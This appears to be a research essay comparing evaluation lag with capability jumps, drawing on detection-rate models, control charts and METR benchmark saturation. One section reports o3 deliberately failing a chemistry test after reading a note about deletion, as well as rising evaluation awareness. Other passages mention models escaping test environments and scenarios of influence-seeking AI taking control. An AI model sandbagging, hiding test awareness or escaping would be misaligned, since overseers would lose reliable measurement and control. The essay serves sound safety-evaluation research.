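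Christiano expects similar ambiguity on a much larger scale. As AI systems gain influence, he writes, "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. For a while people really would be getting richer, and AI's influence might look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would quickly fall behind its rivals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as having no single defining event. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's basic needs. Capability thresholds would be of limited use for that work, even if testers measured them promptly.

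### Reliance before the danger is known

A developer can withdraw a new model fairly easily because few people depend on it. If tests reveal a danger only after months of use, people may already rely on the model in their work, which would make it harder to withdraw.

The US military's break with Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of how hard it is to replace a model already in use, although the break followed a dispute over limits on military use, and nobody had shown the model was dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that the government gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's model Claude, and that the military went on using it in the war with Iran. A Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026) describes staff "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Some tasks went back to being done manually in Excel. One contractor estimated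 that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The Pentagon was still moving classified work to other models in September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It missed its end-of-August target but had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

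The Pentagon took about seven months, which is slow for an emergency but much faster than that contractor feared. It could also turn to other AI companies. But if tests revealed a danger common to all the leading models, institutions might have no safe replacement of similar quality and would have to go back to weaker models or human labour.

Consumers can become attached to a model too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, but brought it back after some paying users objected. According to OpenAI (2026), these users wanted more time to move their work and preferred the older model. This small group delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months, to February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to Small (2026), but more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. OpenAI also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned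 the model.

Christiano takes the argument further in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagines people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". Together they would be much more powerful than the people who delegated to them. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop any attempt to take the work back.

That kind of dependence would take years to develop, whereas an evaluation lag may last only a few months. Most of it would be dependence on AI in general, which could build up just as easily before a jump. A persistent lag makes the problem worse only to the extent that people come to rely on a model's dangerous abilities, or on the model that has them, before tests reveal the danger. A two-year lag would matter much more here than a two-month lag.

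### Slow harm and late testing

Three accounts of gradual catastrophe support the case against a lag less than they seem to. They are mostly about harm that builds up slowly, and much of that harm could happen even if every test were on time.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The "decisive" hypothesis describes an abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

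Her example is set in 2040, when fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Earlier capability evaluations might have prevented the cyberattack in this story, since developers already test for hacking ability, but they would not have prevented the unemployment or the surveillance. Late tests could therefore allow the triggering attack, but so could a jump in hacking ability. If Kasirzadeh is right about the slow weakening, it makes both a persistent lag and a sudden jump more dangerous.

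She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but a weaker one to think it would be permanent.

*What failure looks like* has two parts. In the first, AI makes people much better at reaching goals that they can easily measure, and the measures gradually stop matching what people want. For instance, police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints instead of preventing crime. People slowly lose the ability to steer society through reasoning. In the second part, systems that seek influence behave well for as long as that serves them. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster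 or a serious cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures, and humans lose control.

In both parts of Christiano's story, the problem is what AI systems aim at, so developers could know exactly how capable their models were and still fail. He writes that these problems are worse when progress is relatively fast, but that he is scared even if there are several years to respond. In the comments, Carl Shulman doubts that society would spend long in the first part of the story. He argues that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better-aligned ones and undo much of the damage, but that if people had already lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

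*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that doesn't depend on AI systems seeking power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests. Competition pushes them in this direction, because those that keep humans in charge will lose ground to those that don't.

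People might try to use one institution to correct another, but that can move the problem from one to the other. If a government supports citizens who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on the state just as the state stops needing their taxes. This could happen while the economy grows fast, without any model jumping in capability, and even if every model does exactly what its operator asks.

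Even perfect capability evaluations would not stop this process, because they measure models, while people lose influence through changes in society. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose other measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. But if people start tracking their influence only after they have lost most of it, they may no longer be able to regain it.

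Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the resistance and conflict that have often accompanied disruptive technologies. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. If AI drove large numbers of people out of work, Jedlička would expect organised opposition, perhaps including violent conflict. Such a conflict might create the decisive moment that gradual change otherwise lacks.

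This is a fair criticism, though Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The criticism is also a better reply to worries about slow harm than about late testing, because people can organise against losing their jobs but are unlikely to organise against an ability that tests have not yet revealed.

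### What incidents can teach

A persistent lag may at least produce small, survivable failures that a jump would skip. Each failure would show everyone that the tests had missed something, so people would no longer be falsely reassured and would have a reason to act.

A lag could be considerably less dangerous if people learn from each release. Suppose the first release carries a 2% risk, and people learn enough each time to cut the next release's risk by a tenth. The chance of at least one disaster over 20 releases then falls from 33% to about 16%, below the 20% risk from the single jump. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that the case against a lag depends heavily on how quickly safeguards improve compared with models.

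Christiano points out that incidents may not give enough warning. Strong protection against AI failures may be so expensive that people won't pay for it until they have had a clear warning. But if developers are good at stopping small failures early, there may never be any medium-sized ones. People would then see a long run of minor problems, all apparently under control, before a failure too large to recover from.

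Developers can make small failures more useful by publishing them, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update and with the models that escaped from their test environment in July 2026. Other companies can then test for the same problem before they have an incident. Publishing helps more with known kinds of failure than with a new ability that no one has thought to test.

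## Whether tests can reveal a lag or a jump

When a new model scores far above the last one, its capabilities may have jumped, or the tests may have understated earlier models and only now caught up. A smooth trend in scores is ambiguous too, because tests that understate every model by the same amount produce as smooth a trend as accurate tests. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of how tests miss capabilities.

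### How imperfect tests produce a steady lag

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) work this out mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put all dangerous abilities on one scale, from harmless to most severe. The best model's true level of danger at time *t* is *y_t*. The test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the rate at which tests detect danger at level *y*. The testers' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test detected danger. Tests for anything above *y_t* always come back negative, because the model doesn't have those abilities.

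For the estimate to be no higher than some level *ŷ*, every test between *ŷ* and *y_t* must have missed. Cut that stretch of the scale into thin slices of width d*u*. The tests in the slice at level *u* detect danger with probability *r*(*u*)d*u*, so they miss with probability 1 − *r*(*u*)d*u*. Multiplying the chances of a miss across all the slices gives

*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*),

where the integral runs from *ŷ* to *y_t*, and *F*(*ŷ*) is the probability that the estimate is *ŷ* or lower.

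If sensitivity has the same value *k* at every level, the expected underestimate is (1 − e^(−*k·y_t*))/*k*, which approaches 1/*k* as danger rises. If danger rises by one unit a month, the testers end up about 1/*k* months behind on average and stay there. Tests that sometimes miss things are enough to cause this lag, even if the tests never get worse and progress never speeds up.

The underestimate is smaller at first, because the estimate can't fall below zero. With *k* = 0.5, it is 0.8 units when the true level is 1, 1.8 units at level 5, and 2 units in the long run. Anyone who judged the tests by their accuracy on early, fairly harmless models would overestimate their accuracy on later ones.

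Bova and colleagues then set a danger threshold of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, with danger rising by one unit per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. In their first case, each set's sensitivity is the same at every level. In their second, sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests.

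| | Sensitive tests (*k* = 2) | Weak tests (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Even coverage: average delay before detection** | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Even coverage: chance of never detecting the crossing** | under 0.01% | 8% |
| **Poor coverage above 6: average delay** | just under 0.5 | 1.3 |
| **Poor coverage above 6: chance of never detecting the crossing** | 9% | 41% |

The weak tests' average delay gets shorter when their coverage gets worse, because the average counts only the crossings that the tests detect. With poor coverage above level 6, many late detections become complete misses and drop out of the average. Real estimates of the evaluation lag also leave out the worst cases, because they come from abilities that testers eventually found.

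Poor coverage can also make progress seem to slow. As true danger rises from 6 to 10, the sensitive tests' expected estimate rises only from 5.5 to 6.4. Bova and colleagues describe a similar situation where funding for new tests falls while measured progress slows, and policymakers can't tell whether the slowdown is real. They think commercial competition could cause this, with developers paying for good tests at first, then cutting back as the rewards for releasing early grow. The estimates improve for a while, then fall far behind just past the danger threshold, when people may already believe they understand the danger.

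Concentrating tests on severe dangers instead can make ordinary progress look like a jump. Suppose test sensitivity is 0.1 for dangers below level 6 and 2 for those above it. When true danger is 6, the expected estimate is 1.5, but one more unit of ordinary progress raises the estimate to 6.0. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

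### What the same tests make of a jump

In this formula, the chance that tests have detected a crossing depends on how far the best model is past the threshold, not on how many steps it took to get there. With the weak tests and even coverage, a model 0.2 units past the threshold has about a 10% chance of being detected, while one 5 units past it has a 92% chance. So tests are more likely to detect a jump straight away than a gradual crossing, but the model they detect after a jump is already much more dangerous.

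The tests may still give a badly wrong estimate of the jump's size. If a model jumps from 4.9 to 9.9, testers using the sensitive tests with poor coverage above level 6 have a 91% chance of learning that it has crossed the threshold. But their expected estimate rises only from 4.4 to 6.3, so a jump of 5 units looks like one of about 2. The developer would probably add safeguards suited to a model slightly over the line.

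These figures don't describe any real set of tests. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that it would be hard to infer the tests' sensitivities from the published results. They also say their assumptions probably don't hold in practice. A single scale can't represent dangers that come from a combination of abilities, such as long-term planning and deception. The formula also leaves out false positives, so under it a more sensitive test is always better. In reality, people learn to ignore a test that gives too many false alarms, and Bova and colleagues warn that developers facing a deadline may dismiss even correct warnings as false positives.

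The more general results are safer to rely on. Imperfect tests can produce a steady lag even when no one is careless, and gaps in what they cover can hide both growth in capabilities and the size of a jump.

### How long a lag is as bad as a jump

We can use the delays to make a rough comparison of harm. The illustration below goes beyond what Bova and colleagues do, and its numbers are invented. It measures capability in months of normal progress and calculates cumulative overshoot by adding up how far a model is past the danger threshold for as long as it lacks proper safeguards. By this measure, being far past the threshold for a month is equivalent to being slightly past it for many months.

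Under a lag, overshoot starts at zero and grows at rate *v*. The tests take *L* months to detect the crossing, and the developer needs another *R* months to respond. Overshoot plotted against time forms a triangle with area *v*(*L* + *R*)²/2. A jump takes the model *J* past the threshold at once. If detection takes *D* months and the response again takes *R*, the plot forms a rectangle with area *J*(*D* + *R*).

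Let *v* = 1, *R* = 3, *J* = 5 and *D* = 1.

| | Peak overshoot | Cumulative overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| **Lag of 2 months** | 5 | 12.5 |
| **Lag of 3.3 months** | 6.3 | 20 |
| **Lag of 6 months** | 9 | 40.5 |
| **Jump of 5 months, detected after 1** | 5 | 20 |

The jump produces as much cumulative overshoot as a lag of about 3.3 months, which is more than a 2-month lag produces and about half as much as a 6-month lag. Its peak overshoot equals that of a 2-month lag, so a 3-month lag has a higher peak than the jump but less cumulative overshoot. Cumulative overshoot is the better measure of danger if every month of exposure gives criminals another chance to misuse the model. The peak matters more if the worst harm becomes possible only far above the threshold.

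A lag's cumulative overshoot grows with the square of the total delay, which is why long lags look so harmful. But the break-even point depends on some debatable choices. Squaring the overshoot, so that a model twice as far past the threshold counts as four times as harmful, moves the break-even lag only from 3.3 to 3.7 months. Assuming that normal progress continues after the jump makes more difference. The jump's cumulative overshoot then rises to 28 and its peak to 9, so the break-even lag becomes about 4.5 months measured by cumulative overshoot and 6 months measured by peak overshoot.

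The example also assumes that the jump happens. Suppose instead that the jump has a one in four chance of happening and that the tests are otherwise on time. An ordinary crossing still produces a total of 4.5 because the response takes three months, so the expected total is about 8.4. A lag of just over one month gives the same total.

All of this assumes that testers notice the jump within a month. If they take six months, the jump's cumulative overshoot is 45, slightly more than that of a lag of the same length. The comparison depends heavily on whether jumps are easy to notice.

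### Sudden shifts and slow drift

Factories have a similar problem when a machine goes out of adjustment. Statistical process control, the branch of statistics that deals with it, offers two standard tools. A Shewhart chart plots each measurement separately and signals an alarm if one falls outside set limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the normal average. A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of how far measurements are above the average, subtracting a small allowance each time and keeping the total at or above zero. A second total does the same for low measurements. The chart signals an alarm when either total passes a limit, so a series of small deviations in one direction eventually sets it off.

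A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of measurements each chart needs before an alarm.

| Sudden shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (false alarm)** | 370 | 465 |
| **0.5** | 155 | 38 |
| **1** | 44 | 10 |
| **3** | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Both charts detect a large shift almost at once, but the Shewhart chart is very slow to detect a small one because no single measurement looks unusual. In the chapter's example, the true average rises from 50 to about 56.5, with a standard deviation of 5. No measurement goes outside the Shewhart limits, but the CUSUM chart signals at the fifth measurement after the change. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another chart that uses earlier measurements. In some settings, that chart detected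 small shifts 15 to 40% sooner than a Shewhart chart and large ones about equally fast.

Slow drift takes even longer to detect because the first deviations are tiny. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reprints calculations by F. F. Gan. If the average drifts by 1 standard deviation per measurement, a CUSUM chart gives an alarm after about 5 measurements. At a tenth of that speed, it takes 15 measurements, and at a hundredth, 52.

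But a slow drift has also gone less far by the time of the alarm. In Gan's three cases, from the fastest drift to the slowest, the average has moved by about 5, 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations. The cumulative deviation, which is the area of a triangle like the cumulative overshoot under a lag, is between 11 and 14 in all three. So slow change need not do more total damage before anyone notices, provided someone keeps a running total of the deviations.

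No one chart is the fastest at detecting every kind of change, so factories often run a Shewhart and a CUSUM chart together. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* gives figures for charts that average past measurements and give recent ones more weight. At the slowest of the three drifts, a chart with a long memory needs 53 measurements to detect the drift, compared with 82 for one with a short memory. At the fastest, the long-memory chart is slightly slower, needing 5.3 measurements compared with 4.1.

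AI testers could do something similar by checking each new model for a large departure from the trend while also adding up small ones, but they would have far fewer measurements than a factory. If a new leading model appears every two months, testers would need 20 months to collect the ten measurements that a CUSUM chart needs to catch a shift of one standard deviation. They would also first need a good estimate of the normal trend, because AI capabilities are expected to rise, while a factory's average is meant to stay constant.

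A persistent lag is harder to detect than drift in a factory for another reason. The charts detect changes in the measurements, and a constant lag doesn't cause any. Test results follow the true trend some months behind it, so neither chart would ever give an alarm.

Testers can find a lag by measuring the same model again with better methods. *Frontier Lag* cites a METR finding that elicitation can matter more than the model version on certain tasks, which suggests that old models may have abilities nobody has found. If testers can now get a year-old model to do something dangerous that it failed to do at release, the original tests lagged behind its capabilities. The new result is only a lower bound, so the original tests may have missed even more.

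A jump is easy to catch only if the tests can register it. If models already get nearly full marks on a test, as they do on most of Anthropic's quick biology tests, a much stronger model can score hardly any higher, so the Shewhart chart has no unusual measurement to flag and the CUSUM chart has no deviations to add up. Testers who see full marks can at least tell that they no longer know how capable the model is. They get no such warning if nobody has built a test for the new ability.

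### Models that recognise tests

AI models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model with this ability could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a capability test, or behave better during a test than it would in real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well twelve models recognise tests. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about the source of each transcript, such as whether its purpose seemed to be practical or to measure performance. They chose the questions that worked best for each model, since a question that reveals one model's awareness may not reveal another's.

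The main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier ones. Anthropic's models, for example, went from 0.76 to 0.88 and then 0.89.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, and even if it does, it may not behave differently. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how often models would recognise tests unprompted. That bound depends on the models answering honestly, which nobody has checked.

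There is some evidence that models act on what they notice. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing by O'Brien from the policy institute IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research. During a chemistry test, OpenAI's model o3 found a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a failing set, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but it doesn't measure how often models do so on normal tests, because the note gave o3 an unusually clear reason to fail.

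O'Brien also cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but its outputs mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on such mentions would have concluded that awareness of evaluations had fallen when it had risen.

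In the formula that Bova and colleagues use, sandbagging lowers sensitivity. The sensitive tests with poor coverage above level 6 have a 9% chance of missing the threshold crossing altogether. If models sandbag on half the tests that would otherwise have caught them, sensitivity halves at every level and that chance rises to 30%. If newer models sandbag more often, the lag grows from one model to the next instead of staying constant.

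The problem could be worse than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that tests are independent, which would mean that adding more always helps. A model that consistently hides an ability will deliberately fail every test for it, so a hundred such tests may reveal no more than one.

The effect doesn't have to grow steadily, either. Bova and colleagues suggest that an ability such as deception may at first be hard to find, because a model shows it only in favourable conditions. As the model gets better at it, the ability appears in more conditions and becomes easier to detect. The model may then start to use deception during the tests, which makes detection harder again. A fall in measured danger at that point could mean that the danger has increased.

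O'Brien wants developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, since most of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading it. He also wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings, which would let them use techniques that suppress a model's awareness of being tested.

### The case that the two dangers combine

Some people hold a third view, that the two scenarios shouldn't be ranked because each makes the other worse. If they are right, a jump in capabilities is more dangerous when tests are already behind.

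Late or infrequent tests can make smooth growth look like a series of jumps. In the formula, this happens even when sensitivity is constant, because the estimate stays the same until a test succeeds, then jumps to the model's current level. With the weak tests, true danger rises evenly but the estimate rises in steps of about 2 units on average. Bova and colleagues add that if competition gives testers only a few widely spaced models to examine, the error in their estimates can spike.

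Statistical methods can make the same mistake even with up-to-date data. In an example from *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), two standard change-detection methods mistook a gradual transition for a single sudden change and placed it about halfway through the transition. A method designed for gradual change detected the start of the transition much earlier than the standard methods detected a change.

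A lag may surprise a government about as much as a jump. If it learns today that models have been able to attack power grids for eight months, it is no better prepared than if the ability had appeared overnight. But after a long lag, criminals may have been using the ability for months, so investigators should look for attacks they missed. They wouldn't need to do this after a real jump, because there would be no attacks to find yet.

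Testers can often tell a lag from a jump by giving the new test to older models. If the older models also do well, they already had the ability and the tests were late. If they do badly even with the best elicitation, the new model has probably jumped. Bova and colleagues suggest writing down in advance what results a new test should give if current estimates are right, and what results it should give if they are too low. Both methods work less well if the models are sandbagging.

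A jump can also add to an existing gap. In the earlier illustration, a 6-month lag produces a cumulative overshoot of 40.5 and the jump produces 20, for a total of 60.5 if they happen separately. If the jump occurs in a field where tests run 6 months late, it also goes unnoticed for 6 months while normal progress continues, and the total is 85.5. The extra 25 comes entirely from the five additional months that the jump goes undetected.

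If evaluations already trail capabilities, tests might be more likely to miss a jump. Testers decide which tests to build next partly from their estimates of current models. If those estimates are too low, the new tests will be too easy, and even a modest jump can exceed what they measure. Bova and colleagues warn that such errors can build up, and that testers who rely heavily on past trends may miss a turning point or expect it too late.

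But a jump that people notice could end a long lag. Suppose the same jump is striking enough that testers detect it after one month, despite their 6-month lag on ordinary progress. The developer then has safeguards in place after four months instead of nine. The cumulative overshoot is 28, compared with 40.5 for the lag without a jump, and the peak is 9 in both cases. A jump therefore makes a lag worse only if the tests are bad at detecting both jumps and slow growth, or if the higher level of danger does irreversible damage before anyone can respond. Tests are most likely to miss both because of sandbagging or because the tests are too easy.

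The most worrying combination of a lag and a jump involves AI's ability to do AI research. If models can speed up the development of their successors, a late test of research ability also gives a late warning that other capabilities are about to improve faster. Suppose models cross a danger threshold just as they double the pace of progress, and the tests are 6 months behind on both. In the earlier illustration, *v* is now 2, so the cumulative overshoot for a 6-month lag doubles from 40.5 to 81. The developer has planned for the old pace, so its next model may come out far above the trend. This would look like a sudden jump to anyone who relied on the tests, although it began months earlier with an ability nobody had measured.

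Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which is a reason to take seriously the concern that tests may not reveal a lag or a jump. The concern would be more serious if AI progress resembles a chain reaction, as Yudkowsky suggests, because testers would have to distinguish a model just below the critical point from one just above it.

A company can also see how fast its own researchers finish experiments and how quickly each model improves on the last, so it may notice the acceleration before any capability test reveals the cause. Governments and outside researchers usually can't see this unless the company tells them, and they are the most likely to mistake the acceleration for a sudden jump.

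Faster research could lead to the fast but continuous takeoff that Shah and colleagues consider plausible, rather than to a jump.

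## How quickly tests stop measuring new models

Even when a model isn't sandbagging, a test may miss what it can do because the test is too easy. A test is saturated when the best models score so high, or so alike, that testers can no longer use it to tell them apart. How much saturation adds to the evaluation lag depends on how soon it happens and how long testers take to build a harder test.

### A count of sixty benchmarks

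*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which test general abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. It drew mainly on benchmarks that major developers used in their own reports between January 2022 and November 2025. The paper defines a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum. By this measure, 29 of the 60 are highly saturated.

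The measure divides the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models by the difference that chance alone might produce, then turns this ratio, *R*, into an index, exp(−*R*²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than that difference, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions where the best model gets 90% and the fifth gets 88%, the index is 0.94. If the fifth model gets only 80%, the index falls to 0.28.

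The figure of 29 is rather uncertain because it depends on how the formula counts questions. To stop huge test sets from dominating, the formula uses the square root of a benchmark's number of questions, so the 1,000 questions in the example count as about 32. If all 1,000 counted, the index would drop from 0.94 to 0.13. Akhtar and colleagues sort benchmarks into five groups by saturation, and only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same group when every question counts. The order from most to least saturated hardly changes, so the ranking is more reliable than the total.

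The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling. If the top five models scored between 28% and 30% in the example, the index would be 0.97, which is higher than for scores around 90%. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation" and accept that it is hard to separate from true saturation. The difference matters to testers worried about a jump, because a test on which every model is stuck at 30% has far more room to register a much stronger model than one on which every model gets 90%.

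Keeping the questions secret, so that developers cannot train on them, made no detectable difference to saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything except an enormous effect. The result therefore doesn't show that secrecy is useless, which matters for METR because it keeps about 85% of its time-horizon tasks private. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, though the saturation formula partly guarantees this, because more questions mean less noise.

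### What one snapshot cannot show about speed

Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The trend is not statistically significant. It also doesn't show how fast any benchmark saturated, because the study looked at each one only once. A five-year-old benchmark that is saturated today may have reached that point years ago or only recently.

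The two percentages are hard to reconcile if every benchmark has the same chance of saturating in any given month. Assuming the younger group was 12 months old on average, a 43% saturation rate in the first year implies about 94% after five years, far more than the actual 54.5%. New benchmarks may saturate much faster than old ones did. Or the old benchmarks still in use may be the durable ones, since the study left out benchmarks without reasonably current scores, and developers tend to stop reporting scores on tests that their models have exhausted. We can't tell which explanation is right from data collected at a single point in time.

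Score histories are more helpful. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, was a standard benchmark in the early years of language models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, and that GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Later OpenAI models scored 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. MMLU therefore measured progress well for about three years and hardly at all for the next two.

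A harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, came out in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, was extremely hard for AI in early 2024, but about a year later it had little room left to measure improvement. GPQA, at least, reached that point much faster than MMLU did, though three cases are too few to establish a trend.

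### METR's task suite reaches its limit

METR's time-horizon suite is more relevant to decisions about safeguards than MMLU, which nobody uses to make them, because METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting on its own. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Estimates for strong models became much tighter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

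This improvement lasted about three weeks. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in mid-January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She now works at METR and describes the suite as nearly saturated.

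The interval widens because of how METR turns results into a time horizon. It assumes that a model's chance of completing a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. To fix *h* firmly, testers need tasks well below it, which the model nearly always completes, and tasks well above it, which the model nearly always fails.

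METR had few tasks that Opus 4.6 was likely to fail. The model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which makes *β* about 0.6. The formula then gives the model a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task, and the suite had no longer tasks. Its chance would fall to 20% only at around 120 hours. METR therefore had no data for most of the lower half of the curve, so its estimate depended on a few long tasks and on the curve's assumed shape.

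Small changes therefore had large effects. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. METR later corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. In an analysis of its own methods, METR found that using only the private tasks would reduce it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success lowered the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though a model that never failed those tasks would be better than the real one. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve drops more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

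The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 3.6 doublings. At the doubling times METR estimated in January for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, that is between 11 and 16 months of normal progress, so a jump equal to most of a year's progress could go undetected within one model's interval. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because the models all attempt the same tasks and their estimates share many of the same errors. Still, Lee points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, released two months before, and that nobody could say whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

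The warning about measurements above 16 hours dates from May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's list of recent models without an estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Saturation is one possible reason for such gaps, and another is that METR has limited staff and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

METR's suite has measured the pace of progress better than the abilities of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time. These results are reassuring for forecasters,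 but much less so for a developer who has to decide whether a particular model has crossed a danger threshold.

The slope itself may also be distorted. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that is improving steadily could move through the easier range quickly and appear to have jumped.

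### The price of longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but this is expensive. If two people each completed 50 new tasks that take 32 hours apiece, they would do 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to Lee, so that work would cost at least $160,000. Specialists cost more, and the total could easily exceed a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

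A leading AI company can afford a million dollars, but the cost rises as models improve. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate reported from METR's November update, tasks must be about ten times as long after a year to be equally hard for the best model. A set of 50 tasks would then take 32,000 hours of human work and cost ten times as much.

Testers also need people and time, which money can't always buy. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for a task lasting several weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs to do it. Testers also have to design the tasks, check them and fix the faulty ones while models keep improving. Models partly saturated MirrorCode, a suite of very long programming tasks by METR and Epoch AI, while it was still in development.

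According to one pessimistic forecast from early 2026, if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on any benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities. METR's November update gives some idea of what ruling them out would take. Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, another seven months at the same pace would take them to about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The new suite would need many tasks longer than that to prove the forecast wrong.

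Testers can save much of the money by estimating how long tasks take instead of paying people to do them. In January, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. But METR's analysis suggests that only about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled 32 hours could take 8 hours or 128. The longest estimates are also the most likely to be too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this makes the strongest models look stronger than they are.

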